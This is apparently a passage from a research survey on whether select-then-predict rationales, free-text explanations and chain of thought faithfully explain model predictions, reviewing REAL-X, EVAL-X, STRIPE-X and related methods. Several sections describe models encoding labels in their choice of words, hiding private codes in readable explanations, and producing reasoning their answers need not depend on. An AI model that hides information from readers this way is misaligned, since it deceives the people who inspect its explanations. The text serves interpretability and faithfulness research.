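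INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the important features in the three datasets. The only feature it regularly missed was the switch feature, which determines which of the others matter. Ellinson and colleagues calculate that correcting this omission alone would have raised the share found to at least 99.8%.

### When a synonym changes the extract

For real text, there is no list of true reasons to compare an extract with, so Zheng and colleagues looked at how selectors respond to small edits. They trained two select-then-predict models to classify SST sentences into five grades of sentiment, one based on the design of Lei and colleagues and the other on that of Bastings and colleagues.

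Zheng and colleagues then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "narrative" for "story". They used BERT to generate 30 words that would fit the sentence, and chose the highest-ranked one that a thesaurus also listed as a synonym. Five graduate students checked 100 of these replacements. They judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91.

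Zheng and colleagues counted only word replacements that left the model's label unchanged. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for the model based on Bastings and colleagues' design and 22.6% for the one based on Lei and colleagues', usually by gaining or losing a single word. In the Lei-based model, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word itself, which is easy to understand. In the Bastings-based model, more than 70% were at different words, often five or more words away.

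These figures may overstate the problem. Some replacements broke the grammar, such as "have" in place of "has" after a singular subject. Bastings and colleagues' selector can also give a word a fractional weight. Zheng and colleagues treated every nonzero weight as a selection, so a tiny weight that fell to zero counted as a change.

An unstable extract can still be faithful. If the predictor received different words from two nearly identical sentences, two different extracts accurately record what it received. The experiment does show that selectors respond to differences that people consider irrelevant, and readers can't see this from the extract itself. Deliberate edits can have larger effects. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that inserting short strings of words substantially changed the extracts of five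 select-then-predict models while largely preserving their predictions.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to predict a selector's choices. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten pairs of original and edited sentences with the model's selections marked. They then saw 20 more pairs, each with two sets of markings, and had to say which set was the model's. They were right 45 times out of 80, and guessing would give about 40. Studying examples is the most common way to get to know a model, but it gave these participants no measurable advantage over guessing. The study was small and provided only ten examples to learn from, so it doesn't prove that the selector is impossible to understand.

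### Faithful to the predictor or to the whole system

None of this contradicts Jain and colleagues' claim that FRESH's extracts are "faithful with respect to pred", their name for the predictor. An extract is faithful to the predictor if it contains everything in the input that the predictor used. To be faithful to the whole system, it would also have to contain whatever the selector used to choose it.

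In the Iran example, the extract is faithful only to the predictor. If a tester keeps the mask fixed and changes "Iran" to "Hawaii", the predictor still receives "disappointed" and outputs "negative". But if the tester reruns the whole model on the edited review, the selector chooses a different word and the label becomes positive.

Other papers drop the qualification. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) calls select-then-predict models "inherently faithful" because their classifiers train only on extracts, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls the architecture "interpretable-by-design". A developer could easily restore the qualification by telling users that the system computed the label from these words alone, and that nobody knows why it chose them. That statement would be true, and nobody can guarantee as much about a post hoc highlight.

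Zheng and colleagues doubt that such an extract should be called an explanation. They compare it to the list of numbers that the last layer of an image classifier receives from the earlier layers. The last layer computes the label from these numbers alone, so the exclusion argument applies here too. But researchers rarely present the numbers as the explanation of a prediction, because the layers that produced them are opaque.

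People can read an extract and judge whether it supports the label, which they cannot do with a list of numbers. But reading it doesn't help them understand how the selector chose the words.

### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

Whether a guarantee about the predictor is enough depends on what people use the extract for. Jacovi and Goldberg consider disputing a decision, debugging a model, and taking its advice.

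Someone disputing a decision might object that the model wrongly ignored part of the text, or that the highlighted words do not justify the result. An extract helps with the second objection because it shows what the predictor received. But in the Iran example, the proper objection is that the film's subject counted against it in the model's decision. The extract seems to refute this, since the model's operator could truthfully reply that the predictor never received the word "Iran".

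Jacovi and Goldberg give another example, a long and mixed review of a book holder. One imaginary model selects only the word "nice" and predicts that the review is positive. We can't tell from the extract whether the product's sturdiness affected this prediction, because the selector may have taken sturdiness into account before choosing "nice". A second model selects a kind of summary of the review, which makes such influences seem easier to check, but the same doubt applies if its selector is opaque. A better test, which works equally well on a classifier with no extract, is to edit the remarks about sturdiness and rerun the whole model.

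A developer debugging the model wants to know whether it focused on the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. In the Iran example, the fault is in the selector, but the extract gives the developer no reason to look there. It suggests instead that the predictor overreacts to "disappointed". The developer might then retrain the predictor on the same extracts, but 180 out of 200 would still be negative, so the predictor would learn the same probability of .90.

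The risk is greatest for people who rely on the model's advice, because they don't know the right answer. They may base their trust in a prediction on whether the highlighted words look sensible. "Disappointed" looks sensible, so it increases their trust in a label that depended on the name of a country. An extract of punctuation would reduce their trust, even if the selector had responded to good evidence throughout the text.

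### Should the prediction or the rationale come first?

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a mismatch between how a select-then-predict model appears to work and what its selector may actually do. People expect it to gather evidence and then decide, but the selector may already have decided. The extract therefore lacks what they call aligned faithfulness, meaning that an accurate account of the model's steps also matches what people take those steps to mean. They propose a different order, called predict-select-verify:

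1. The predictor labels the full text.
2. The selector chooses a highlight to support that label.
3. The predictor runs again on the highlight alone, and the highlight is acceptable only if the label stays the same.

The predictor has already made the decision, so the selector can't influence it. The highlight can't reduce accuracy either, whereas FRESH makes 90% more errors than a full-text classifier on SST-2, according to figures Jacovi and Goldberg compiled.

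This design also makes a sufficiency test informative again, because the predictor processes the full text in one run and the highlight in the other, and the two labels can differ. The third step is a pass-or-fail sufficiency test, and there is no guarantee without it.

A highlight can pass the test and still leave out evidence. Suppose a full-text classifier gives "negative" a probability of .90 for the review of the Iranian film and .60 for "disappointed" alone. The label is the same, so "disappointed" passes even though the highlight omits "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg guarantee only that the highlighted words support the decision, not that they include all the evidence behind it. They also concede that "nice" would probably be useless as evidence about the book holder, even in a model of this kind.

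To make the highlights more informative, Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking why the model chose one label *rather than another*. A user picks an alternative label and marks words that seem to support it. If the predictor gives the alternative label for those words alone, a search finds the smallest addition that restores the original label. They also automate the user's part. In one example, a BERT classifier had wrongly filed a news item about faulty Siemens phones under science and technology instead of business. It labeled the item correctly without the headline. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to bring back the error, so a developer knows where to look.

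Zheng and colleagues prefer the rationale to come first. They want the selector to be an "unbiased evidence collector" that gathers all the relevant information and leaves the decision to the predictor. They also object that Jacovi and Goldberg's procedure may produce arbitrary labels, because it runs the classifier on texts with words masked out, which are out-of-distribution inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg's design partly addresses this objection, because BERT was originally trained to restore masked words and they also train their classifier on randomly highlighted texts. But their procedure searches for highlights that produce a particular label instead of picking them at random, and Hase and colleagues argue that such searches can exploit unfamiliar fragments. Training on random highlights makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Jacovi and Goldberg give examples of the procedure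 without measuring its reliability.

The alternative that Zheng and colleagues prefer has a more basic problem, because it needs a selector that people understand. They acknowledge that no standard method exists for interpreting the kind of network selectors use. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an extract could serve as a genuine summary if the selector had no access to the prediction task, but they knew of no model with this property in 2020. FRESH doesn't have it either, since its selections come from a classifier trained on the task. A selector that always keeps the first twenty words has this property, but those words may not contain the evidence.

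The table compares what the two existing designs can guarantee with what a select-then-predict model could guarantee if people understood its selector and knew it had no access to the task.

| Claim about the highlight | Select-then-predict, opaque selector | Predict-select-verify | Select-then-predict, understood selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor used no other part of the text | Yes | No | Yes |
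| The predictor gives the same label from the highlight alone | Yes, automatically | Yes, if it passes the check | Yes, automatically |
| The selector chose it after the decision, as evidence | No | Yes | No |
| The selector chose it without regard to the decision | No | No | Yes |
| It contains everything in the text that affected the label | No | No | Only together with the selector's rule |

Jacovi and Goldberg judge select-then-predict models more harshly. They list six claims that people might reasonably make about a highlight, including that it is sufficient for the decision and that it contains all the information behind the decision. They conclude that these models guarantee none of the six. Their judgment differs because they include any decision that the selector has already made, whereas the two "yes" entries for an opaque selector concern only the predictor's output.

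Even a selector that people understand may base its choice on words it leaves out of the extract. Suppose it always keeps the longest sentence of a review. Adding a few words to another sentence could make that sentence the longest, which would change the extract and perhaps the label. A user couldn't predict this from the original extract alone, but could if they knew the rule.

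## Can training or testing stop the selector from deciding?

Training and testing can only partly stop the selector from deciding the label. Training can stop a predictor from learning a code in the selector's choice of words, and some tests can detect such a code. But none of the main remedies prevents an opaque selector from working out the label first and then choosing words that support it.

### Training the predictor on random selections

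A code has no effect if the predictor never learns to read it. Jethani and colleagues therefore designed REAL-X, a method that keeps the selector's choices out of the predictor's training. It tosses a fair coin for every feature, hides the feature if the coin lands tails, and trains the predictor to recognise the label from whatever remains. The selector learns to choose features for this predictor. Each part maximizes the average of its own objective:

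predictor: log g(y | u ⊙ x)

selector: log g(y | s ⊙ x) − λ × (number of features kept)

Here u is the random mask, s is the selector's mask, and g(y | …) is the probability the predictor gives the correct label. Coin tosses set u independently of the label, so the predictor cannot learn to infer the label from u itself. After perfect training, the predictor would output the true probability of the label given only the visible values.

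EVAL-X is a predictor trained in the same way but used only for testing. It exposed L2X's one-pixel code for handwritten digits. The table shows each method's accuracy on those digits when its own predictor classifies the selected pixels and when EVAL-X classifies the same pixels.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
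| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

BASE-X uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor jointly. The 30-point gap between them under EVAL-X therefore comes from how the predictor is trained, not from a better optimiser. REAL-X still loses seven points, perhaps because its selector learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor.

This comparison favours REAL-X because its selector was trained against a predictor with the same objective as EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings measure plausibility, but they show that REAL-X's selections contained medical evidence.

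A simpler test, training a new predictor on the selected features and checking its accuracy, would not expose a code because the new predictor can learn it too. If L2X marks each digit with a particular pixel, the new training data pair that pixel with that digit, and the new model can learn the pairing just as L2X's own predictor did. The last stage of FRESH also trains a new classifier on finished extracts, so good accuracy at that stage cannot rule out a code either.

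EVAL-X is trained on words kept by coin toss. This leaves about 50 words of a 100-word text, give or take five, so a 20-word extract is unlike almost anything in its training. The number of possible selections also doubles with every extra feature, and the predictor has to work on all of them. Ellinson and colleagues tested REAL-X on credit-card records with artificial labels, where a customer's age determined which other features mattered. REAL-X found only 48% to 79% of the important features.

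### Filling the gaps with random values

Ellinson and colleagues' alternative, Hide&Seek, trains the selector and predictor jointly but replaces unselected features with random values from the data. In their café example, the predictor receives another day's temperature when the real one is not selected, so a missing temperature can no longer signal warm weather. Hide&Seek identified the switch feature in a median of 100% of cases on the three artificial datasets where INVASE identified it in about half. On the credit-card records, it found 87% to 96% of the important features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

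However, Hide&Seek's masks are fractional. A feature with a mask value of 0.3 counts as unimportant because it falls below 0.5, yet 30% of the feature's true value still goes into the predictor's input. The by-construction argument depends on excluding unselected features, and Hide&Seek does not fully exclude them.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible with all-or-nothing masks and replacements drawn from the correct distribution given the selected features. This holds only if the choice of features to replace doesn't depend on their values. Suppose the input is a single coin toss, 0 or 1, and the label equals the toss. A selector keeps every 1 and replaces every 0 with a new toss. The predictor then receives a 1 three-quarters of the time instead of half, and whenever it receives a 0, the label is certainly 0, even though the selector kept nothing. Ellinson and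 colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem with another way of drawing replacements that they tried. They did no experiments on text, where a random word in the middle of a sentence would be easier to spot than a random temperature.

### What a fixed predictor cannot prevent

REAL-X's training rewards the selector for choosing whatever makes the correct label look most likely. If a negative review contains three words of praise and three of criticism, the best three-word extract is the criticism. The predictor treats "dull" as ordinary evidence, not as a code for the label, but the selector has already decided that the review is negative. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector, which picks the most negative words whenever it has decided on "negative", would do well on this objective.

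Puli and colleagues use a small example to show how a selector can hide the reason for its choice from the reader. Three fair coins, a, b and c, each give 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label matches a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it matches b with probability 0.9. A selector that may keep only one coin does best by looking at c, then keeping a if c is 1 and b if c is 0.

Suppose it keeps a, and a is 1. For someone who knows only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is

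½ × .9 + ½ × .5 = .70

The selector chooses a only when c is 1, so seeing a selected raises the probability to .90. A jointly trained predictor would learn to output .90. REAL-X's predictor ignores the code and would output .70, but the explanation given to the reader still omits c.

Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X behaves this way under a tight limit. In a simulation like the coin example, it matched the encoding selector on at least 80% of inputs. In another test, each image had four patches, and a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When REAL-X could keep only one patch, it always chose the relevant animal, leaving out the colour.

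### Penalizing the evidence left behind

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* changes the selector's training objective instead. A third network, the complement adversary, learns to predict the label from the unselected words, and the selector learns to make those predictions fail. A selector that passes on only a full stop leaves the adversary almost the entire review, so it receives a large penalty.

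Zheng and colleagues' longer extracts, which contain both the relevant words and the cue, would satisfy the adversary because it cannot detect which part of the extract the predictor uses.

The coin example shows that a code can survive even without this padding. When c is 1 and the selector keeps a, b and c remain. They predict the label no better than guessing, because b is irrelevant when c is 1 and c only determines which coin matters. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, which also tests what remains after removing the explanation, gives this selector the best possible score. A complement adversary has the same task as ROAR's retrained model, so it would not penalize this selector either.

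The 2019 paper's selector also predicts the label from the full text, then uses that prediction to choose the words. This helps prevent meaningless extracts, but it means the selector is designed to decide on a label before it chooses any words.

### When joint training settles on poor extracts

Joint training can also fail without any code. In the two-sentence example from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, suppose the first sentence is the more informative. If the selector happens to start with the second sentence, the predictor learns from that sentence alone and does badly on the first. The selector then has no reason to change. The paper calls this trap interlocking, and illustrates it with these losses, where lower is better:

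| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1, but a pair that has settled on the second sentence has a loss of 2, and changing either part alone would increase it.

Changing the selection probability gradually doesn't help. Let π be the probability that the selector picks the first sentence. The expected loss is 20 − 19π with the first predictor and 2 + 8π with the second. With the better predictor at each π, the loss starts at 2 when π is 0, rises to about 7.3 when π is two-thirds, and falls to 1 when π reaches 1. The paper proves that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the loss is linear in the selection probabilities, and the minimum of linear functions is concave, so it can have a separate low point at each end.

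The paper's remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that uses soft weights and keeps learning from sentences the selector rarely picks. Under certain conditions, this predictor's loss has one local minimum instead of two. A2R trains the selector to work with both predictors and penalizes differences between their outputs.

Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, collected results for A2R and Lei and colleagues' original model on six sets of beer and hotel reviews. A2R's extracts overlapped more with human-marked words than the original model's did on four sets, and less on two. For beer smell, A2R's overlap score was 63.2 out of 100, compared with 58.1 for the original model, but for palate (mouthfeel) it was 57.4, compared with 65.5. Even eliminating interlocking completely would leave encoding possible, because the predictor would still learn from the selector's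 choices.

Hu and Yu address both problems with a guide, a separate classifier that reads the full text and gives each word a weight. During training, they add random noise to these weights and push the selector to choose words the guide weights highly. The noise is meant to make positions unreliable as signals. Later in training, they gradually reduce the pressure on the selector to zero and instead train the predictor to match the guide's predictions.

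They tested the method, G-RAT, by planting a code. Before the main training, they taught the selector to signal the label by keeping or dropping the first word, and stopped when the signal reached a set accuracy. On reviews of the beers' palate, the results were:

| Accuracy of the planted code | Overlap, Lei and colleagues' model | Overlap, G-RAT | Label accuracy, G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 62.1 | 82.2% |
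| 70% | 0.2 | 50.4 | 83.9% |
| 75% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 82.6% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 86.9% |

The guide repaired a weak code but not a strong one. When it failed, the extracts contained almost none of the relevant words, but accuracy did not fall, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the failure.

### Attacking the predictor's shortcuts

A predictor can learn to rely on a misleading pattern that is absent from the original dataset. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) attributes this to how the selector samples the text. Full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector happens to pass on full stops mainly from positive ones, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as evidence of a positive review. Its feedback then reinforces the selector's choices.

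Liu and colleagues first show that a predictor can easily fit meaningless extracts. They had a selector pick 10% of each beer review without regard to the label, and trained a predictor on these extracts. Its accuracy on the training reviews was about 95%, while a classifier trained on full texts scored about 58% on the same extracts. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had largely memorised its training data, and the extracts were out-of-distribution inputs for the classifier.

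Their remedy is an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that will make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give each label a probability of 50% for whatever the attacker picks. This training reduced the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to about 50%, the rate expected if the attacker's words had no effect on the predictor's choice.

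The extracts also overlapped more with human-marked words. On beer reviews, overlap was between 0.9 and 9.0 points higher than with Lei and colleagues' model in all nine comparisons. For hotel service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1. Liu and colleagues used only one random seed for the text experiments, but the direction of the change was consistent.

Mixed reviews are harder to handle because a positive review may contain a genuine complaint, which the attacker can pick. The predictor would then learn to treat real criticism as uninformative. Liu and colleagues reply that complaints are at least as common in negative reviews. In the worst case, half the examples train the predictor toward a probability of 1 for "negative" and half toward 0.5, so it settles at 0.75 and still gives the right label.

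This protects accuracy, but the attack would miss a selector that decides on "negative" and then passes "dull" to the predictor, because the predictor has learned nothing false about "dull". The attacker can lower the predictor's confidence in the word, but cannot reveal that the selector chose it to support a decision already made.

### One model that outputs a label and a small extract

Bassan and colleagues avoid a separate predictor altogether. Their method, sufficient subset training, uses one network to choose the extract and to label both the full input and the extract. The training cost is

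cost = prediction error + λ × (disagreement between the two labels) + ξ × (size of the extract)

The alternative is to search for a small sufficient extract after training. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one is NP-complete for a neural network even when a fixed placeholder replaces the hidden features, so no efficient method is likely to exist for large inputs. One search method, SIS, took an average of 15 seconds per film review, while their trained network took about a thousandth of a second. But SIS preserved the label in 97.9% of reviews, about as often as the trained network, and kept fewer words (23%).

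The size of the extract depends heavily on what replaces the hidden words. When Bassan and colleagues trained with random words instead of placeholders, the network kept about 50% of a film review, up from 29%, and the label stayed the same in 95.7% of cases. An extract half as long as the review explains little, but random words are a harder test because they can point towards the opposite label.

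The opposite happened on handwritten digits. With random values in the hidden pixels, the network kept only 0.65% of each image, about five of 784 pixels, and preserved the label 99.1% of the time. This result should raise suspicion after L2X. The selection and prediction components share hidden layers and are trained together, so the network could learn to encode the digit in its choice of pixels. Bassan and colleagues measured the extracts' size, speed and sufficiency, none of which would distinguish such a code from real evidence.

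A code could not change the model's label here, because the label comes from the full input, but it could make an empty explanation pass the sufficiency check. An extract of real evidence can also mislead if it is chosen to support a label the model has already picked. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanation methods with access to the predicted class can select features that make that class look more likely than it is and leave out features that are evidence against it.

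### Testing for encoding

EVAL-X gives an explanation a high score if the selected values, without the code, make the correct label likely. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible score does not encode. This guarantee no longer holds when a length limit makes the best score unattainable, because an encoding explanation can then score higher than a non-encoding one.

They therefore add a penalty for encoding and call the result STRIPE-X:

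STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the choice adds about the label)

The second term is the mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose these features, given the features' values. It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. The weight α scales this penalty, and Puli and colleagues set it to 20.

The table shows both scores for the three coins. EVAL-X is the average natural log of the probability given to the correct label, so higher is better, and guessing gives −.69.

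| What the selector keeps | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | No | −.69 | −.69 |
| Always a | No | −.61 | −.61 |
| a or b, depending on c | Yes | −.44 | −2.48 |
| c, and a or b depending on c | No | −.33 | −.33 |

If the selector can keep two coins, the honest selection in the last row has the best score on both measures. If it can keep only one, the encoding selector scores best on EVAL-X but worst on STRIPE-X. Puli and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. A score below that of guessing is therefore a warning sign of encoding. On the artificial film reviews, where Llama 3 usually left out the sentence that determined which adjective mattered, its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

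*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage in almost the same way, as a change in the label's probability when someone learns which selector made the selection. It also covers leakage about the hidden features. The coin selector has both kinds, since its choice of *a* reveals that *c* is 1 and makes the label more predictable.

STRIPE-X is difficult to apply to ordinary text. It requires estimates of the label's probability for many different selections, and of how often the selector makes each selection when the selected values are the same. In the Llama 3 test, all the reviews followed two templates, and Puli and colleagues scored only the five most common selections. In real reviews of several hundred words, almost every selection would occur only once, leaving little data for these estimates. Puli and colleagues also warn that errors in the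 estimates can give non-encoding explanations bad scores if α is large, and can leave encoding explanations undetected if α is small.

### Which premises the remedies restore

Encoding undermines the first premise of the by-construction argument, that the predictor receives only the extract. The predictor also gets information from the choice of words, while the premise suggests that it gets only their content. Encoding doesn't affect the second premise, that the predictor's output cannot depend on anything it doesn't receive. REAL-X does the most to restore the first premise in the sense that readers expect, because its predictor receives only the selected features and has no opportunity to learn a code.

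The table shows what each method can guarantee about the predictor and whether its extract must also reveal the reasons for the selector's choice.

| Method | Predictor receives only the selected features | Predictor cannot use a code | Extract reveals the selector's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Yes | Yes, if training succeeds | No |
| Hide&Seek | No, because masks are fractional | Not guaranteed, but none found in tests | No |
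| Complement adversary | Yes | No | No |
| A2R | Yes | No | No |
| G-RAT | Yes | No, although it repaired weak planted codes | No |
| Liu and colleagues' attacker | Yes | Only codes that the attacker finds | No |
| Sufficient subset training | No, the label comes from the full input | No | No |

The last column matters for faithfulness to the whole system. A selector that doesn't encode would meet that standard with respect to the label, because its extract would contain every informative feature that influenced its choice. Puli and colleagues suggest training selectors to maximize STRIPE-X directly, but leave this to future work.

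## Does the argument hold for free-text explanations and chain of thought?

The argument holds for a free-text pipeline, because the predictor receives only the generated explanation. But it guarantees less than it does for text extracted from the input, because generated text can be false. The argument does not hold for chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning and then its answer. The model still has access to the question when it answers, so the answer need not depend on the reasoning.

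### An early free-text pipeline

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for the sentence pairs in SNLI and trained a pipeline on them. In one pair, the first sentence describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The label is "neutral", meaning the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. The annotator explained, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

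One network learned to write explanations like this from the two sentences, and another learned to predict the label from the explanation alone. The second network predicted the correct label for 96.8% of human-written explanations. With generated explanations, the better of two pipelines reached 81.7% accuracy, about two points below that of a model that predicted the label from both sentences and then explained it.

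The pipeline lost so little accuracy because the wording of these explanations usually reveals the label. Camburu and colleagues had asked for sentences that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." They also found that annotators used templates. Explanations of neutral pairs often took the form "Just because … doesn't mean …", while explanations of pairs where the second sentence follows from the first used "implies". Annotators rewrote the least informative of these, about 11% of the explanations, but similar phrases also occur in good explanations, such as "does not imply" in the swing example.

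Some correct explanations don't reveal the label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but it explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" contradicts "No person is in the park".

Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones. They judged 64.3% correct for the better pipeline, 49.8% for a simpler version, and 34.7% for the model that predicted the label first. They take this as evidence that the pipeline reaches its correct labels for the right reasons. But the comparison favours the pipelines, because they trained and selected them only for their explanations and selected the other model for label accuracy. The better pipeline also got more labels right than explanations, so it must often have reached the right label from a wrong or incomplete explanation.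 The predictor may need only the phrase "does not imply" to choose a label, regardless of the rest of the explanation.

A generator that writes "does not imply" has in effect already chosen "neutral", so it raises the same doubt as an opaque selector. It also has more freedom than a selector, which can only pass on words from the input. Camburu and colleagues' generator had a vocabulary of about 12,000 words, so a single word could carry up to 13.6 bits, more than a selector could convey by choosing four words from a 20-word text.

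### When an explanation needs the question

One item in CoS-E, the set of commonsense questions, is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." In a strict pipeline, the predictor receives the rationale and the options but not the question, so it has to guess the question.

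Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much this matters by training copies of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on different inputs. The table shows each copy's accuracy in percent. CoS-E has three options per question in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11. For e-SNLI, the "question" is the sentence pair. The question-only figures follow from the accuracy gains reported in the paper.

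| Dataset | Human rationale only | Human rationale and question | Question only | Generated rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 69.2 | 53.5 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.6 | 80.8 | 61.8 | 45.5 |

Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is not a valid assumption for every task. Adding the question to a human rationale raised accuracy by 12 points on CoS-E v1.11 and nearly 6 on v1.0, but by only 1 on e-SNLI. The gain on e-SNLI was probably smaller because its annotators had to write self-contained explanations.

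A poor sufficiency score therefore need not mean that an explanation is unfaithful. A model might choose "have fun" because a hamburger with friends suggests a good time. The rationale would then describe the model's reasoning accurately, even though nobody could repeat that reasoning without seeing the question.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the complete pipeline, in which one T5 model writes the rationale and another predicts from it. On both versions of CoS-E, the pipeline scored about 16 points lower than a model that predicted directly from the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a good rationale depends on the label it supports, so the generator has to work out the answer implicitly, although it never trained on the answers. The same predictor was more accurate, at 62.0% on v1.0 and 53.2% on v1.11, when its rationales came from a joint model that produced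 the label and rationale together. This shows that the joint model's rationales were better clues to the correct answer, not that they were more faithful.

The architecture of a joint model doesn't guarantee that its label and rationale are connected, so Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two ways to check. The first adds increasing amounts of random noise to the model's input. On CoS-E v1.0, labels and rationales both held up under moderate noise and broke down at about the same noise level. The second removes the words that matter most for the label and retrains the model. This worsened the rationales more than removing random words did, and removing the words that mattered for the rationale had the same effect on the labels.

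Wiegreffe and colleagues present these results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise check is fairly easy to pass, since enough noise will ruin any network's output. In the hamburger example, the model no longer gave a valid answer at the noise level where its rationale failed. A label and a rationale can also depend on the same words for different reasons.

### Explanations that leak the label

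For the hamburger question, the joint model's explanation was "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do." A predictor could easily get the answer from this sentence, but the sentence gives no reason for it.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say that an explanation leaks the label when an observer can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. With a T5 model as the observer, they estimated that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. They do not consider leakage a fault in itself, since good explanations often point clearly to an answer. A strict pipeline requires leakage, because the predictor cannot be reliably right unless the explanation determines the label.

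To separate useful content from leakage, they measure how much an explanation improves the observer's predictions when the observer also has the input. They calculate this gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, and they raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 99%. The other 100 lower it from 80% to 70%. The overall gain is 16.1 points, but the adjusted score is only (19 − 10) / 2 = 4.5.

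Human explanations scored 4.3 on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E. A system that wrote its explanation before choosing a label scored only 0.6 and 3.8, while one that wrote an explanation for every possible label and then chose between them scored 6.7 and 10.3. Neither system was a strict pipeline, because both predictors also received the input, but the results still count against the idea that writing the explanation first makes it more informative about the model.

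### Private codes in readable text

Readable text can also contain a code that only the predictor understands. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in natural-language autoencoders, which explain a network's activations (its internal states). A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Users treat a good reconstruction as evidence of a faithful description, although the method's inventors warned that the training objective does not force descriptions to be faithful.

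This is the strict design with an activation in place of a label. A good reconstruction shows that the description is sufficient for the reconstructor, but not that it is true. Dingeto tested a released system that explains activations of Qwen 2.5, a language model with seven billion parameters. Its reconstruction score was .84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced individual claims in the descriptions with false alternatives. The replacement noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims.

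The true share is probably higher, because in a control the procedure detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. But reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing and got much worse when the content words were masked, which suggests that the general topic accounted for most of the score.

The codes appeared in experiments with artificial data, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Dingeto exposed these codes by swapping in an independently trained reconstructor, much as Jethani and colleagues did with EVAL-X. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

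Dingeto's remedy trains the explained network itself to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. On artificial data, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they were right only 44% to 46% of the time, up from nearly 0% without the remedy. The method covers only facts that the developer chose in advance.

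### Why chain of thought is not a strict pipeline

Each token a language model generates can depend on all the text before it. An answer that follows a chain of thought can therefore depend on the question x as well as the reasoning r, so it has the looser form g(x, r) rather than the strict form g(r).

*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (2025) calls giving the reasoning before the answer "explain-then-predict", and describes chain of thought as a later name for it. This order allows the reasoning to influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But changing the question while keeping the reasoning fixed could still change the answer.

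An explanation can be faithful even without a guarantee, since a model may well rely on reasoning that it could have ignored. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, therefore go too far when they call prompted explanations "intrinsically unfaithful" on the grounds that the model merely generates them alongside the label. Experiments are needed to test whether a model relies on the reasoning it generates.

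A developer could restore the guarantee by giving a second run of the model only the reasoning, without the question. Unless the reasoning repeated everything relevant, the second run would risk the losses that Wiegreffe and colleagues measured. The developer also wouldn't know why the first run wrote that reasoning.

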